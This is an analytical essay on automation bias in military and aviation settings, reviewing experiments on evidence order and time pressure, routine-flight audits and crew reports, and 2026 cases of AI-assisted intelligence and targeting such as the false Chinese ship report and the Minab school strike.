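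Adelman found that officers give more weight to the first evidence when they can explain away the latest information, and to the latest evidence when they cannot. Psychologists call these *primacy* and *recency* effects, respectively. Experienced officers may therefore cling to their first impression, but they may also abandon a sound identification because of one late fact that they find hard to explain.

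This agrees well with the recognition theory. It also fits the IFF error on the *Vincennes*, where the crew could explain away the civil reply that followed the military one. Adelman's finding suggests that the crew would have given the later reply more weight if only an airliner could have sent a civil reply.

The experiments found order effects even in experienced participants, but they do not show whether experience reduces these effects. Pairs showed them too, possibly because both officers received the evidence in the same order. A colleague who goes through the evidence afresh, as the day operator did at Marshall, may be a better safeguard than one who has followed it from the start.

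The order of events is sometimes evidence. An officer is not biased for treating an aircraft that turns away just after a warning differently from one that turned away before it. The crew of the first probably heard the warning, while the second may only have been following its route.

### Conflicting evidence in a simulated warship

After the *Vincennes* inquiry, the US Navy began its own research programme, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes a laboratory with six stations modelled on an Aegis cruiser, including those of the captain, the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor. One aim was to find out whether trained naval personnel show the biases that psychologists had found in other people, such as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or favour evidence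 for what one already believes. Hutchins and Duffy thought that this bias "may have been operating" on the *Vincennes*.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports early results from ten teams that each worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship and did not answer warnings. An expert observer noted 148 errors, about five per run.

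| Error | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Losing the overall tactical picture | 33 |
| Not acting on a message from the team | 21 |
| Being slow to detect or respond to an aircraft or ship of interest | 15 |
| Not verifying a reported track | 6 |

The crew of the *Vincennes* made similar errors, such as failing to verify the reported descent. In one of the simulated encounters, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one. Rogers's own account of the shootdown relies on a similar mix-up. The laboratory result makes such a mistake more plausible, but it does not resolve the objections about timing and distance.

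Circumstances strongly influenced how often teams lost track of the situation, with one of the five scenarios accounting for 18 of the 33 cases. Laboratory conditions may also have contributed to some errors, since the teams had only about an hour and a half of preparation and improved as they went on.

The teams also made little effort to test their beliefs. A team could have turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft turned to follow it or continued on its way, but only one team did. A few teams pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but mostly to prepare to fire rather than to see how it would respond. This resembles confirmation bias, but busy officers might neglect a useful test without favouring either answer. Hutchins and Kowalski did not think they could mark a team down for failing to turn the ship, because the Navy had no agreed standard requiring it.

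The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and had no correct outcome. This made them realistic, but it also meant that experimenters could not tell from the tally whether officers gave too much weight to evidence that supported their view. To measure that, an experimenter would need to know how strong each piece of evidence was, or change only the order of the evidence, as Adelman and Bresnick did.

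### Reporting a climb as a descent

Fogarty's diagnosis of the *Vincennes* coordinator goes well beyond these findings. The Patriot officers drew different conclusions from the same information, but Adelman does not describe them as misreading it. An officer who sees that an aircraft is climbing and decides that it could still attack is weighing the altitude oddly, whereas the coordinator announced that a climbing aircraft was descending.

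The three students in the study by Manzey and colleagues who misreported the nitrogen flow came somewhat closer to this, but they were answering from memory, whereas the coordinator was giving a running commentary with the correct altitude still on his console. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there are a weaker parallel, because they described the signs only after the flight.

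These results fit better with the less dramatic account of his error, in which he misread a figure and didn't check it because he expected an attack. The naval teams made a similar kind of slip when they confused track numbers in a simulated combat information centre. Adelman's results show that experienced officers can interpret a fact to suit what came before it. Fogarty's diagnosis requires more than these two ordinary failings, because it implies that the expectation alone produced the wrong figure.

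An experiment could distinguish the two accounts. The Navy's laboratory could record every voice channel separately and each operator's actions at the console. Researchers could lead some operators to expect an attack and others to expect an airliner, show both groups the same climbing aircraft, and compare the altitudes they call out. If slips alone were responsible, both groups should report false descents equally often, but the group expecting an attack should report more if expectation contributed. Moving the range on the screen would show whether operators were taking the false figures from it.

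## Experiments with a time limit

People in a hurry have less time to work out their own answer or check the computer's, so they might rely on the computer more. Experimenters have tested this by giving people different amounts of time for similar tasks.

Relying more on an aid under time pressure does not necessarily lead to more errors. Hurried people usually judge worse on their own, while a computer's advice is often as good as before, so following it more often can make sense. Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an aid. With plenty of time, she follows 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. In a hurry, she follows 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong. The table shows her results with a good aid and a poor one.

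| | Aid right 90 times, no hurry | Aid right 90 times, hurry | Aid right 60 times, no hurry | Aid right 60 times, hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times she follows the aid | 76 | 89 | 64 | 86 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Right advice rejected | 18 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 83 | 72 | 62 |

When she hurries with the good aid, she follows wrong advice twice as often but makes five more correct decisions, because she rejects less good advice. When she hurries with the poor aid, she makes ten fewer correct decisions. At these rates, hurrying doesn't change her number of correct decisions when the aid is right 80% of the time. An experimenter who counted only the wrong advice she followed would find more automation bias with both aids and miss the improvement with the good one.

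### Finding targets and planning missile strikes

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found much the same pattern in a simulated search for targets from an unmanned aircraft. They varied how reliable an automated aid was and how long people had to evaluate its recommendations. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

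The researchers suggested that time pressure might even stop people from neglecting a good aid. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a follow-up with 72 students, likewise treats following the aid when short of time as a useful rule of thumb that people can learn. But a system can be reliable for one kind of target and not for another. A Patriot crew that followed this rule in Iraq in 2003 would have been right about all nine ballistic missiles and wrong about the two friendly aircraft.

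In another experiment from 2009, people got the computer's help only if they asked for it. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, analyses results from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to planned missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. The planners also had to put urgent missions first and favour missiles that were likely to hit. They could match the missiles by hand or call up a computer-generated plan, which always met the equipment requirements but was usually not the best possible.

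In one scenario, each person had five minutes to plan, which earlier trials had shown to be a comfortable amount of time. The other scenario began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of making more calls to the automation were about twice as high in this scenario (plausible range 1.16 to 3.42 times). Plan quality did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The automation may have made up for the lost time, or 90 seconds may have been enough.

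The extra calls are weaker evidence than they look, because the new orders also gave people a second plan to make. Someone who asked for the computer's help once per plan would have called it twice in the hurried scenario, even without feeling rushed. Separating the two causes would have required another group whose priorities were also reversed but who had plenty of time.

The computer never proposed an invalid plan, so this experiment could not show whether haste makes people accept one. It did produce examples of disuse. Some people refused to use the automation because they expected to do better by hand, and the researchers had the impression that the new orders disrupted these people most. Several others said afterwards that they should have called up the computer's plan but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The person with the best result in the hurried scenario accepted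 the computer's plan as good enough and then changed two of the missile assignments.

### Ten seconds for a tissue image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The participants judged 20 images on their own and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a working AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

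The researchers measured reliance by comparing how far each expert's second estimate was from the first and from the AI's. A score of 0 meant the expert had kept the first estimate, and 1 meant the expert had adopted the AI's. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

A rise of this size could have been sensible. Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by 13.55 percentage points on average when they had no time limit and by 15.29 when they did. Suppose that the AI's errors were as large as those of an unhurried expert and independent of them. To get the best combined estimate, an expert should weight each source in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. An unhurried expert should then give the AI a weight of 0.50, and a hurried one should give it slightly more:

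15.29² ÷ (15.29² + 13.55²) ≈ 0.56

On these assumptions, the best weight rises by 0.06, the same amount as the experts' measured reliance. The AI's true errors may have been different from those assumed, but the rise in reliance alone does not show that the countdown made the experts biased.

The experts were more accurate with the AI overall. When they used it, their average error was 11.74 points without the countdown and 12.23 with the countdown, so the time limit increased their error by about half a point, compared with 1.7 points when they worked alone. This suggests that the AI reduced the effect of time pressure, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

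The researchers measured harmful advice against the minimum of 25% tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. They counted the cases in which an expert working alone had put the image on the correct side of this threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Experts corrected a mistake by following the AI 29 times. Those who switched sides of the threshold to agree with the AI were therefore wrong more often than right, even though its advice reduced the experts' average error.

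The countdown did not make these harmful changes more common, but it may have made them worse. The average error was 27.79 points in the 19 cases with the countdown and 19.42 in the 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but did not test the difference for significance. The errors varied so widely within each group that a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance.

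The study's measure of reliance also has a problem. Nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so it is unclear how much the experts' estimates would have changed anyway. For example, an expert might say 30% in the first round and 36% in the second only because such estimates are hard to repeat. If the AI said 40%, the expert's reliance score would be 0.6. A countdown probably makes estimates less consistent, which could raise the score even if the experts paid no more attention to the AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency.

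Other research has produced different results. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on automation less when time was critical. They conclude that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

### Thirty seconds for a puzzle

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece on military AI, reports the much more alarming result that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint by two researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The preprint uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. It does report such an odds ratio, but people's behaviour changed much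 less than the figure suggests.

In the experiment with the time limit, 485 people each tried seven puzzles that had an obvious but wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot on six of them. The researchers had set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, and did not tell the participants. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and let the other 257 take as long as they liked. Late answers counted as wrong.

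| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its advice when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its advice when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers by people who used the chatbot at least twice, on puzzles where it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
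| Correct answers by the same people, on puzzles where it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Correct answers by people who used it once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |

Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people with the limit consulted it slightly less and were no more likely to follow its wrong answers. One reason may be that typing a question and reading the reply used up some of their 30 seconds. The missile planners, by contrast, could save time by calling up the computer's plan, and the pathologists had the AI's estimate in front of them without having to ask for it.

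The tripled odds come from an analysis that pools this experiment with two others. It covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it gave them a wrong answer. They could then follow that answer, reject it and solve the puzzle, or reject it and still get the puzzle wrong. The first column below is calculated from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

| After wrong advice | No limit and no reward for correct answers | 30 seconds |
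|---|---|---|
| Followed it | About 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | About 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | About 6% | 13.8% |

The odds ratio compares only the first two rows. Without a time limit, people followed the wrong advice about four times for every correct override. With the limit, they did so about 13 times. But the share who followed the advice rose by only about four percentage points. The ratio roughly tripled mainly because fewer of the people who rejected the advice went on to find the right answer. If all rejections are counted, the odds of following wrong advice rise by only about a quarter.

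The estimate is also very imprecise. Shaw and Nave put the odds ratio at 3.19, with a plausible range from 1.03 (almost no effect) to 9.88. In the timed experiment alone, the share who followed wrong advice was 72.3% rather than 80%, perhaps because the two calculations treat unanswered puzzles differently.

Even without a time limit, the share of people who followed wrong advice overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was always the obvious one, and more than half of the people without a chatbot got their puzzle wrong, so many who followed the advice might have given the same answer unaided. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot. With no time limit, people without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when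 it was set to give wrong ones.

Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy but left the chatbot's influence almost unchanged. The gap in their accuracy between puzzles with right and wrong advice was 59.6 points without the limit and 59.2 points with it. If haste had made them depend more on the chatbot, the gap should have been wider with the limit.

Using the chatbot may even have been reasonable under the time limit. It was right about half the time, so people who used it at least twice solved roughly 50% of the puzzles without a limit, about as many as those who hardly used it. With the limit, they solved about 42%, compared with 34% for the others. People chose for themselves whether to consult it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, advice that is right half the time is worth considering if you would otherwise be right only a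 third of the time and cannot tell which of your answers are wrong.

### Haste without danger

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. The missile planners were competing for a $60 gift certificate, and a late answer to one of the Wharton puzzles counted as wrong. An air-defence crew may be killed if it waits too long, or kill other people if it fires too soon. These stakes might make a crew check more carefully or make it harder to think. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions and lead them to rely on automation at the wrong times, but a time limit alone may not produce that much stress.

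With a fixed countdown, people also know exactly how long they have. In hospitals, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a countdown on each one, so a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult sample and hurry through the easy ones. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had to judge for himself how long he could wait. Someone in his position can misjudge the deadline as well as the aircraft, and a fixed countdown removes the first kind of error.

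The experiments' time limits are also hard to compare with the times in accident reports. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, so a limit of ten seconds may be only slightly too short. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but almost nothing to check. Extra time helps only if people can make a useful check in the time available.

The experiments also mostly leave out noise, fatigue and competing emergencies. Rogers was fighting gunboats while he made his decision, whereas the pathologists and puzzle solvers had one task at a time. Rosbach and colleagues list sleep, emotional state, physical condition and relations with coworkers among the sources of clinical stress that their timer did not reproduce. The missile-planning session lasted an hour, so it could not show how people use an aid near the end of a long watch.

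Training may matter more than any of these. The missile planners did better in their second scenario than in their first, and Boussemart and colleagues warn that trained Navy planners might behave differently from their students. They also cite earlier research in which people under time pressure stuck to a method they had already learned, even when it was a poor one. If crews do the same, those trained to trust their system, as the Patriot crews were, should follow it more when rushed, and those who have learned to rely on their own judgement should follow it less.

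## Systems in service: routine flights, incident reports and AI-assisted intelligence

Accident inquiries leave out the times when a lapse did no harm, so they can make an ordinary lapse look like a cause. If crews skipped a check before eight out of ten accidents, the check may sound vital, but it matters much less if they also skip it on eight out of ten safe flights.

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Being told that an outcome had happened made people think it more likely and changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. Anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will similarly give its civil IFF reply more weight than the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

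### Observers on routine flights

Airlines get part of the missing count from *line operations safety audits*, which Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s. A trained observer sits behind the pilots on ordinary flights, promises them confidentiality, and records each error and its outcome. In *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006), Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect reported that crews in these audits made at least one error on about 80% of flights. About a quarter of the errors led to another error or left the aircraft in a less safe state, such as flying at the wrong speed, and the rest had no consequences.

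In Key Dismukes and Ben Berman's NASA study, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), observers recorded 899 departures from procedure during 60 flights. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, such as leaving out a required call, which works out to six or seven per flight. An investigator who found that many lapses on the cockpit recording of a crashed airliner might well blame complacency, even though that number was about average for the flights observed.

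Audits also help explain why pilots continue bad approaches. The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that about 4% of approaches are unstabilised, and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. In a million flights, crews would continue nearly 39,000 unstabilised approaches, almost all of which end safely.

The practice can still be dangerous. Suppose that there is one landing accident per million flights, and that half of these accidents follow an unstabilised approach. An unstabilised approach would then be 24 times as likely to end in an accident as a stabilised one:

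(0.5 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.96) = 24

But only one in every 80,000 unstabilised approaches would end in an accident, and no pilot flies nearly that many in a career, so the Turkish Airlines captain could not have learned the risk from his own landings.

Pilots may be more careful with an observer behind them. The observer can hear that a pilot missed a call, but can't tell whether he took in what he saw on an instrument. Equipment failures are also rare during audited flights. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 flights, an audit of 500 flights has about a one-in-200 chance of including it. Audits therefore measure how crews routinely check much better than what they do when the automation is wrong.

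### Reports from crews

Voluntary reports are better at capturing rare faults. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others for the US aviation regulator, which usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. NASA has received more than two million reports, many about mistakes that someone caught in time.

For *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (1998), Dismukes and two colleagues read 107 reports in which crews had neglected one task while busy with another. In 69% of them, the crew had neglected to monitor the aircraft or the other pilot. The competing task was often a conversation or a radio call. Fixation in service may therefore begin with something ordinary, like the light bulb on Eastern Air Lines 401.

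The 69% is a share of reports, not flights. Nobody knows how many crews had the same conversation but kept monitoring, or how many lost track of the aircraft but did not report it. The number of reports can rise because errors become more common or because people become more willing to report them.

People can also report only the errors they discover. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could not have reported their navigation fault before the ship ran aground, because they did not know about it. Reports therefore miss people who accepted a wrong output and never found out, the group in which automation bias should be most common. They may also miss crews who rejected a correct warning without consequences, for the same reason.

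Little public data of either kind exists on the AI systems that armed forces now use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists who quote unnamed officials about cases that went badly or nearly did.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

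Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarises CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely. They found that its contents came from a chatbot and stopped the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

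The story is based on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon and the command responsible for special operations in the Pacific did not comment. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* lists several details missing from the account, including what the misidentified material was, which checks the report had passed, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added an interpretation.

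Automation bias is a plausible explanation for the case, but the published facts do not prove it. The journalist Joshua Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example, but he acknowledges in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used the AI. It would be a commission error only if the analyst had evidence against the chatbot's answer. The analyst probably had some of the underlying intelligence, having asked about it, but nobody has said publicly whether it contradicted the chatbot or was merely unclear.

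The commanders made a different mistake by trusting a report that appeared to come from a colleague. The air-warfare adviser on the *Vincennes* did much the same when he passed on false altitudes from people he knew to be reliable.

### How a machine's output loses its label

A commander can be suspicious of a chatbot's answer only if he knows it came from a chatbot. The label identifying its source can disappear in a few ordinary steps, without anyone hiding it.

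| Step | What the next person receives | What that person may no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers an analyst's question | A statement about a ship's cargo | Which source supports the statement, and which parts the chatbot inferred |
| Software turns the answer into a standard report | A document like any other | That a chatbot drew the conclusion |
| A commander acts on the report | An order to prepare a boarding | That the order depends on one uncertain claim |

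A standard format can also make readers think that someone has checked the contents. The large screens on the *Vincennes* had a similar effect, since they displayed the label "F-14" without showing that it was based on a single stray reply.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

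Checking reports is less efficient when nothing marks the ones that came from a chatbot. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports. Analysts wrote 90 of them from original sources, and 5% of those are wrong. The other ten repeat a chatbot's conclusions, and 30% of those are wrong. That makes 7.5 wrong reports on average, three of them from the chatbot. If the headquarters has time to check ten reports and knows which ones came from the chatbot, it can find 40% of the errors by checking those ten. If it can't tell which those are and picks ten at random, it will find about 10%.

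A missing label can also make one source look like two. If a second analyst asks another chatbot about the ship, and that chatbot has access to the first report, its answer will agree with the report without adding evidence. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm failed for the same reason.

According to CNN's sources, similar mistakes had happened before, and different parts of the US government use different tools with no shared standard for verifying their output. Summers (2026) argues more generally in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that governments can ban a weapon, but that "a judgment folded into a process is much harder to regulate". A label marking AI use would help only if it stayed attached to the particular claim, because a note that an analyst used AI in a report might mean only that it corrected the spelling.

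### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. An unnamed official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that a preliminary US assessment found American forces at fault.

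The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images studied by Amnesty International showed that a wall had separated the school from the compound by 2016. An American analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* takes this account from Bloomberg's reporting on the unpublished Pentagon investigation.

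American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how to do it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

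More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. They were still waiting for an official explanation on 24 March, when Military Times published *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Later reports do not establish whether Maven proposed the site or a person had already put it on a list.

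The unofficial accounts changed over the year. In March, officials who had considered AI as a cause thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. By late September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with bad intelligence and old imagery.

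These accounts are compatible. People let the database go out of date, and others may have failed to check it because they expected Maven to do so. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, which would be an omission error. Evidence against the record was available, because the school had its own website and satellite images showed a playground.

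Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven was never meant to find old records, staff misunderstood what it did, much as the Turkish Airlines pilots did not know that a faulty altimeter could close the throttles. In that case, telling staff what the software did not check would help more than telling them to be more vigilant.

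It is also unclear how much difference Maven made. Planners without it might have used the same database and chosen the same target. But the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance.

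Hindsight affects this case too, because investigators who say that staff relied "too heavily" on AI are judging how much staff should have checked when they already know that the building was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people to do the work in 2017. A shortage of trained staff would leave fewer people to catch a bad record, regardless of how much they trusted the software.

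There is no published official finding on the cause. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October the Pentagon described it as ongoing, while unnamed sources said that senior officials meant to hold the report until after the November elections. The cause was still unstated on 22 November, according to a summary of The Atlantic's reporting in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but this does not establish how far staff trusted Maven.

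Palantir has built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Central Command added public data on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*. Some defence officials privately warned that a similar strike was still quite likely.

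The public data could improve the software because they come from outside the military's own database. A tool that only compared the old record with other copies of it would have approved the school again. Even with better data, staff may come to treat the absence of a warning from the new tool as proof that a target is valid. They would have more reason to do so this time, because Palantir designed the tool to look for such problems.

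### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described Lavender, a system that Israeli forces reportedly used to identify members of Hamas in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong.

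The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

On the officers' figures, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. The twenty-second check would hardly have helped catch these errors, because confirming that someone is a man doesn't show whether he is connected with Hamas. It was a weaker check than the Patriot crew's IFF query in 2003, which could have identified the Tornado as friendly if the aircraft's equipment had worked.

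The officers also said that the army had allowed them to adopt Lavender's list without examining the raw intelligence. If that is true, commanders had decided in advance to accept the errors. An officer who approved names in seconds might have trusted the machine, or he might have had doubts and followed instructions. In the second case, automation bias would not explain his approvals, and only a change in the instructions would have made him check. The officers allege very heavy reliance on the machine, but their testimony is not enough to distinguish between these two causes.

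### Errors per strike

Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts American strikes in Iran at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them, which gives a rough count of how often the military used it. Dividing the known mistakes by 13,500 would not give an error rate for Maven's users, because the public does not know how many other strikes hit the wrong place or how many bad suggestions staff rejected. Staff may also have rejected good suggestions, which would be disuse.

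A comparison with strikes planned without AI would help. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced the technology, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. However, more strikes or looser rules could also have caused the increase, and the increase does not show whether staff followed wrong suggestions.

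A military could audit its staff much as airlines do, by recording each suggestion, what they checked and what they decided. It would still have to find out afterwards whether each suggestion was right. Unlike airlines, which always learn whether a flight landed safely, targeting staff often cannot establish who was in a building they have destroyed, so some wrong approvals would never be counted.

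## Trials of displays and aids

After the *Vincennes* inquiry, the US Navy set out to build a display that would make mistakes like the crew's less likely. The work was part of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), the research programme that also tested naval teams in a simulated Persian Gulf.

The designers first looked at how officers make decisions. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) cites an analysis of 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. In 103 of these decisions, officers were working out what was going on, and about 87% of the time they matched the situation to a familiar pattern. In the other 80, they were choosing what to do, and they compared several options only about 5% of the time. This fits the recognition theory, so the designers concentrated on helping officers to recognise a situation correctly.

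As on the *Vincennes*, officers using existing screens had to work out changes in altitude in their heads, perhaps while switching between three or four aircraft. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers in the programme's early tests sometimes recalled a climbing aircraft as descending, or the reverse, and attributes this to the limits of short-term memory. The false report of a descent in 1988 therefore looks less exceptional, although the coordinator did not need to rely on memory.

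### The Navy's decision support system

The system was for the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the ship's defence. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe its six modules in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

| Module | What it shows | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | One aircraft's current readings, labelled and aligned, and the system's own verdict of threat or non-threat | Reading one figure as another |
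| Track history | A plot of the aircraft's altitude and distance over time, with the reach of both sides' weapons | Taking a climb for a descent |
| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, running from the earliest to the latest useful distance | Forgetting a warning or a defensive step |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a verdict, and the assumptions it requires | Holding on to a first impression |
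| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing whether each reading fits a typical threat | Judging by one striking reading |
| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks in order, with the latest alert for each | Neglecting one aircraft while dealing with another |

The "basis for assessment" module is the one aimed most directly at scenario fulfilment. For Flight 655, it might have listed the aircraft's course towards the ship and its failure to answer warnings as evidence of a threat. The evidence against would have included its climb and its civil IFF reply. To judge the aircraft a threat, an officer would have had to assume that a military pilot was sending a civil code. That was possible, but the officer would have seen that it was an assumption. The module would probably not have listed the military reply that misled the identification supervisor, because the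 ship's main computer never attached it to the airliner.

In their 1993 paper, Hutchins and Kowalski proposed filtering out background traffic so that officers saw only aircraft of possible interest. But officers who tried early versions wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to fire, so the designers left it unfiltered in the later version. Officers could then still find an aircraft that the software had wrongly judged unimportant, but they had more to look at. The priority list was a compromise, since it ranked the tracks but left lower-priority ones on the map.

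### Eight teams with and without the system

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight experienced teams. Each team worked through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with the new system beside its usual displays and two with the usual displays alone.

With the system, teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but no more or less likely to warn aircraft or point a fire-control radar at them.

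The teams' messages provide the clearest evidence that the display itself helped. About a fifth of all messages were requests or attempts to clear something up. Teams using the system sent fewer of these about speed, altitude, electronic signals and the overall picture, all of which it displayed. They asked just as often where a track was on the map and how an aircraft had responded to a warning, neither of which it displayed. A general boost from trying something new would probably have reduced both kinds of question.

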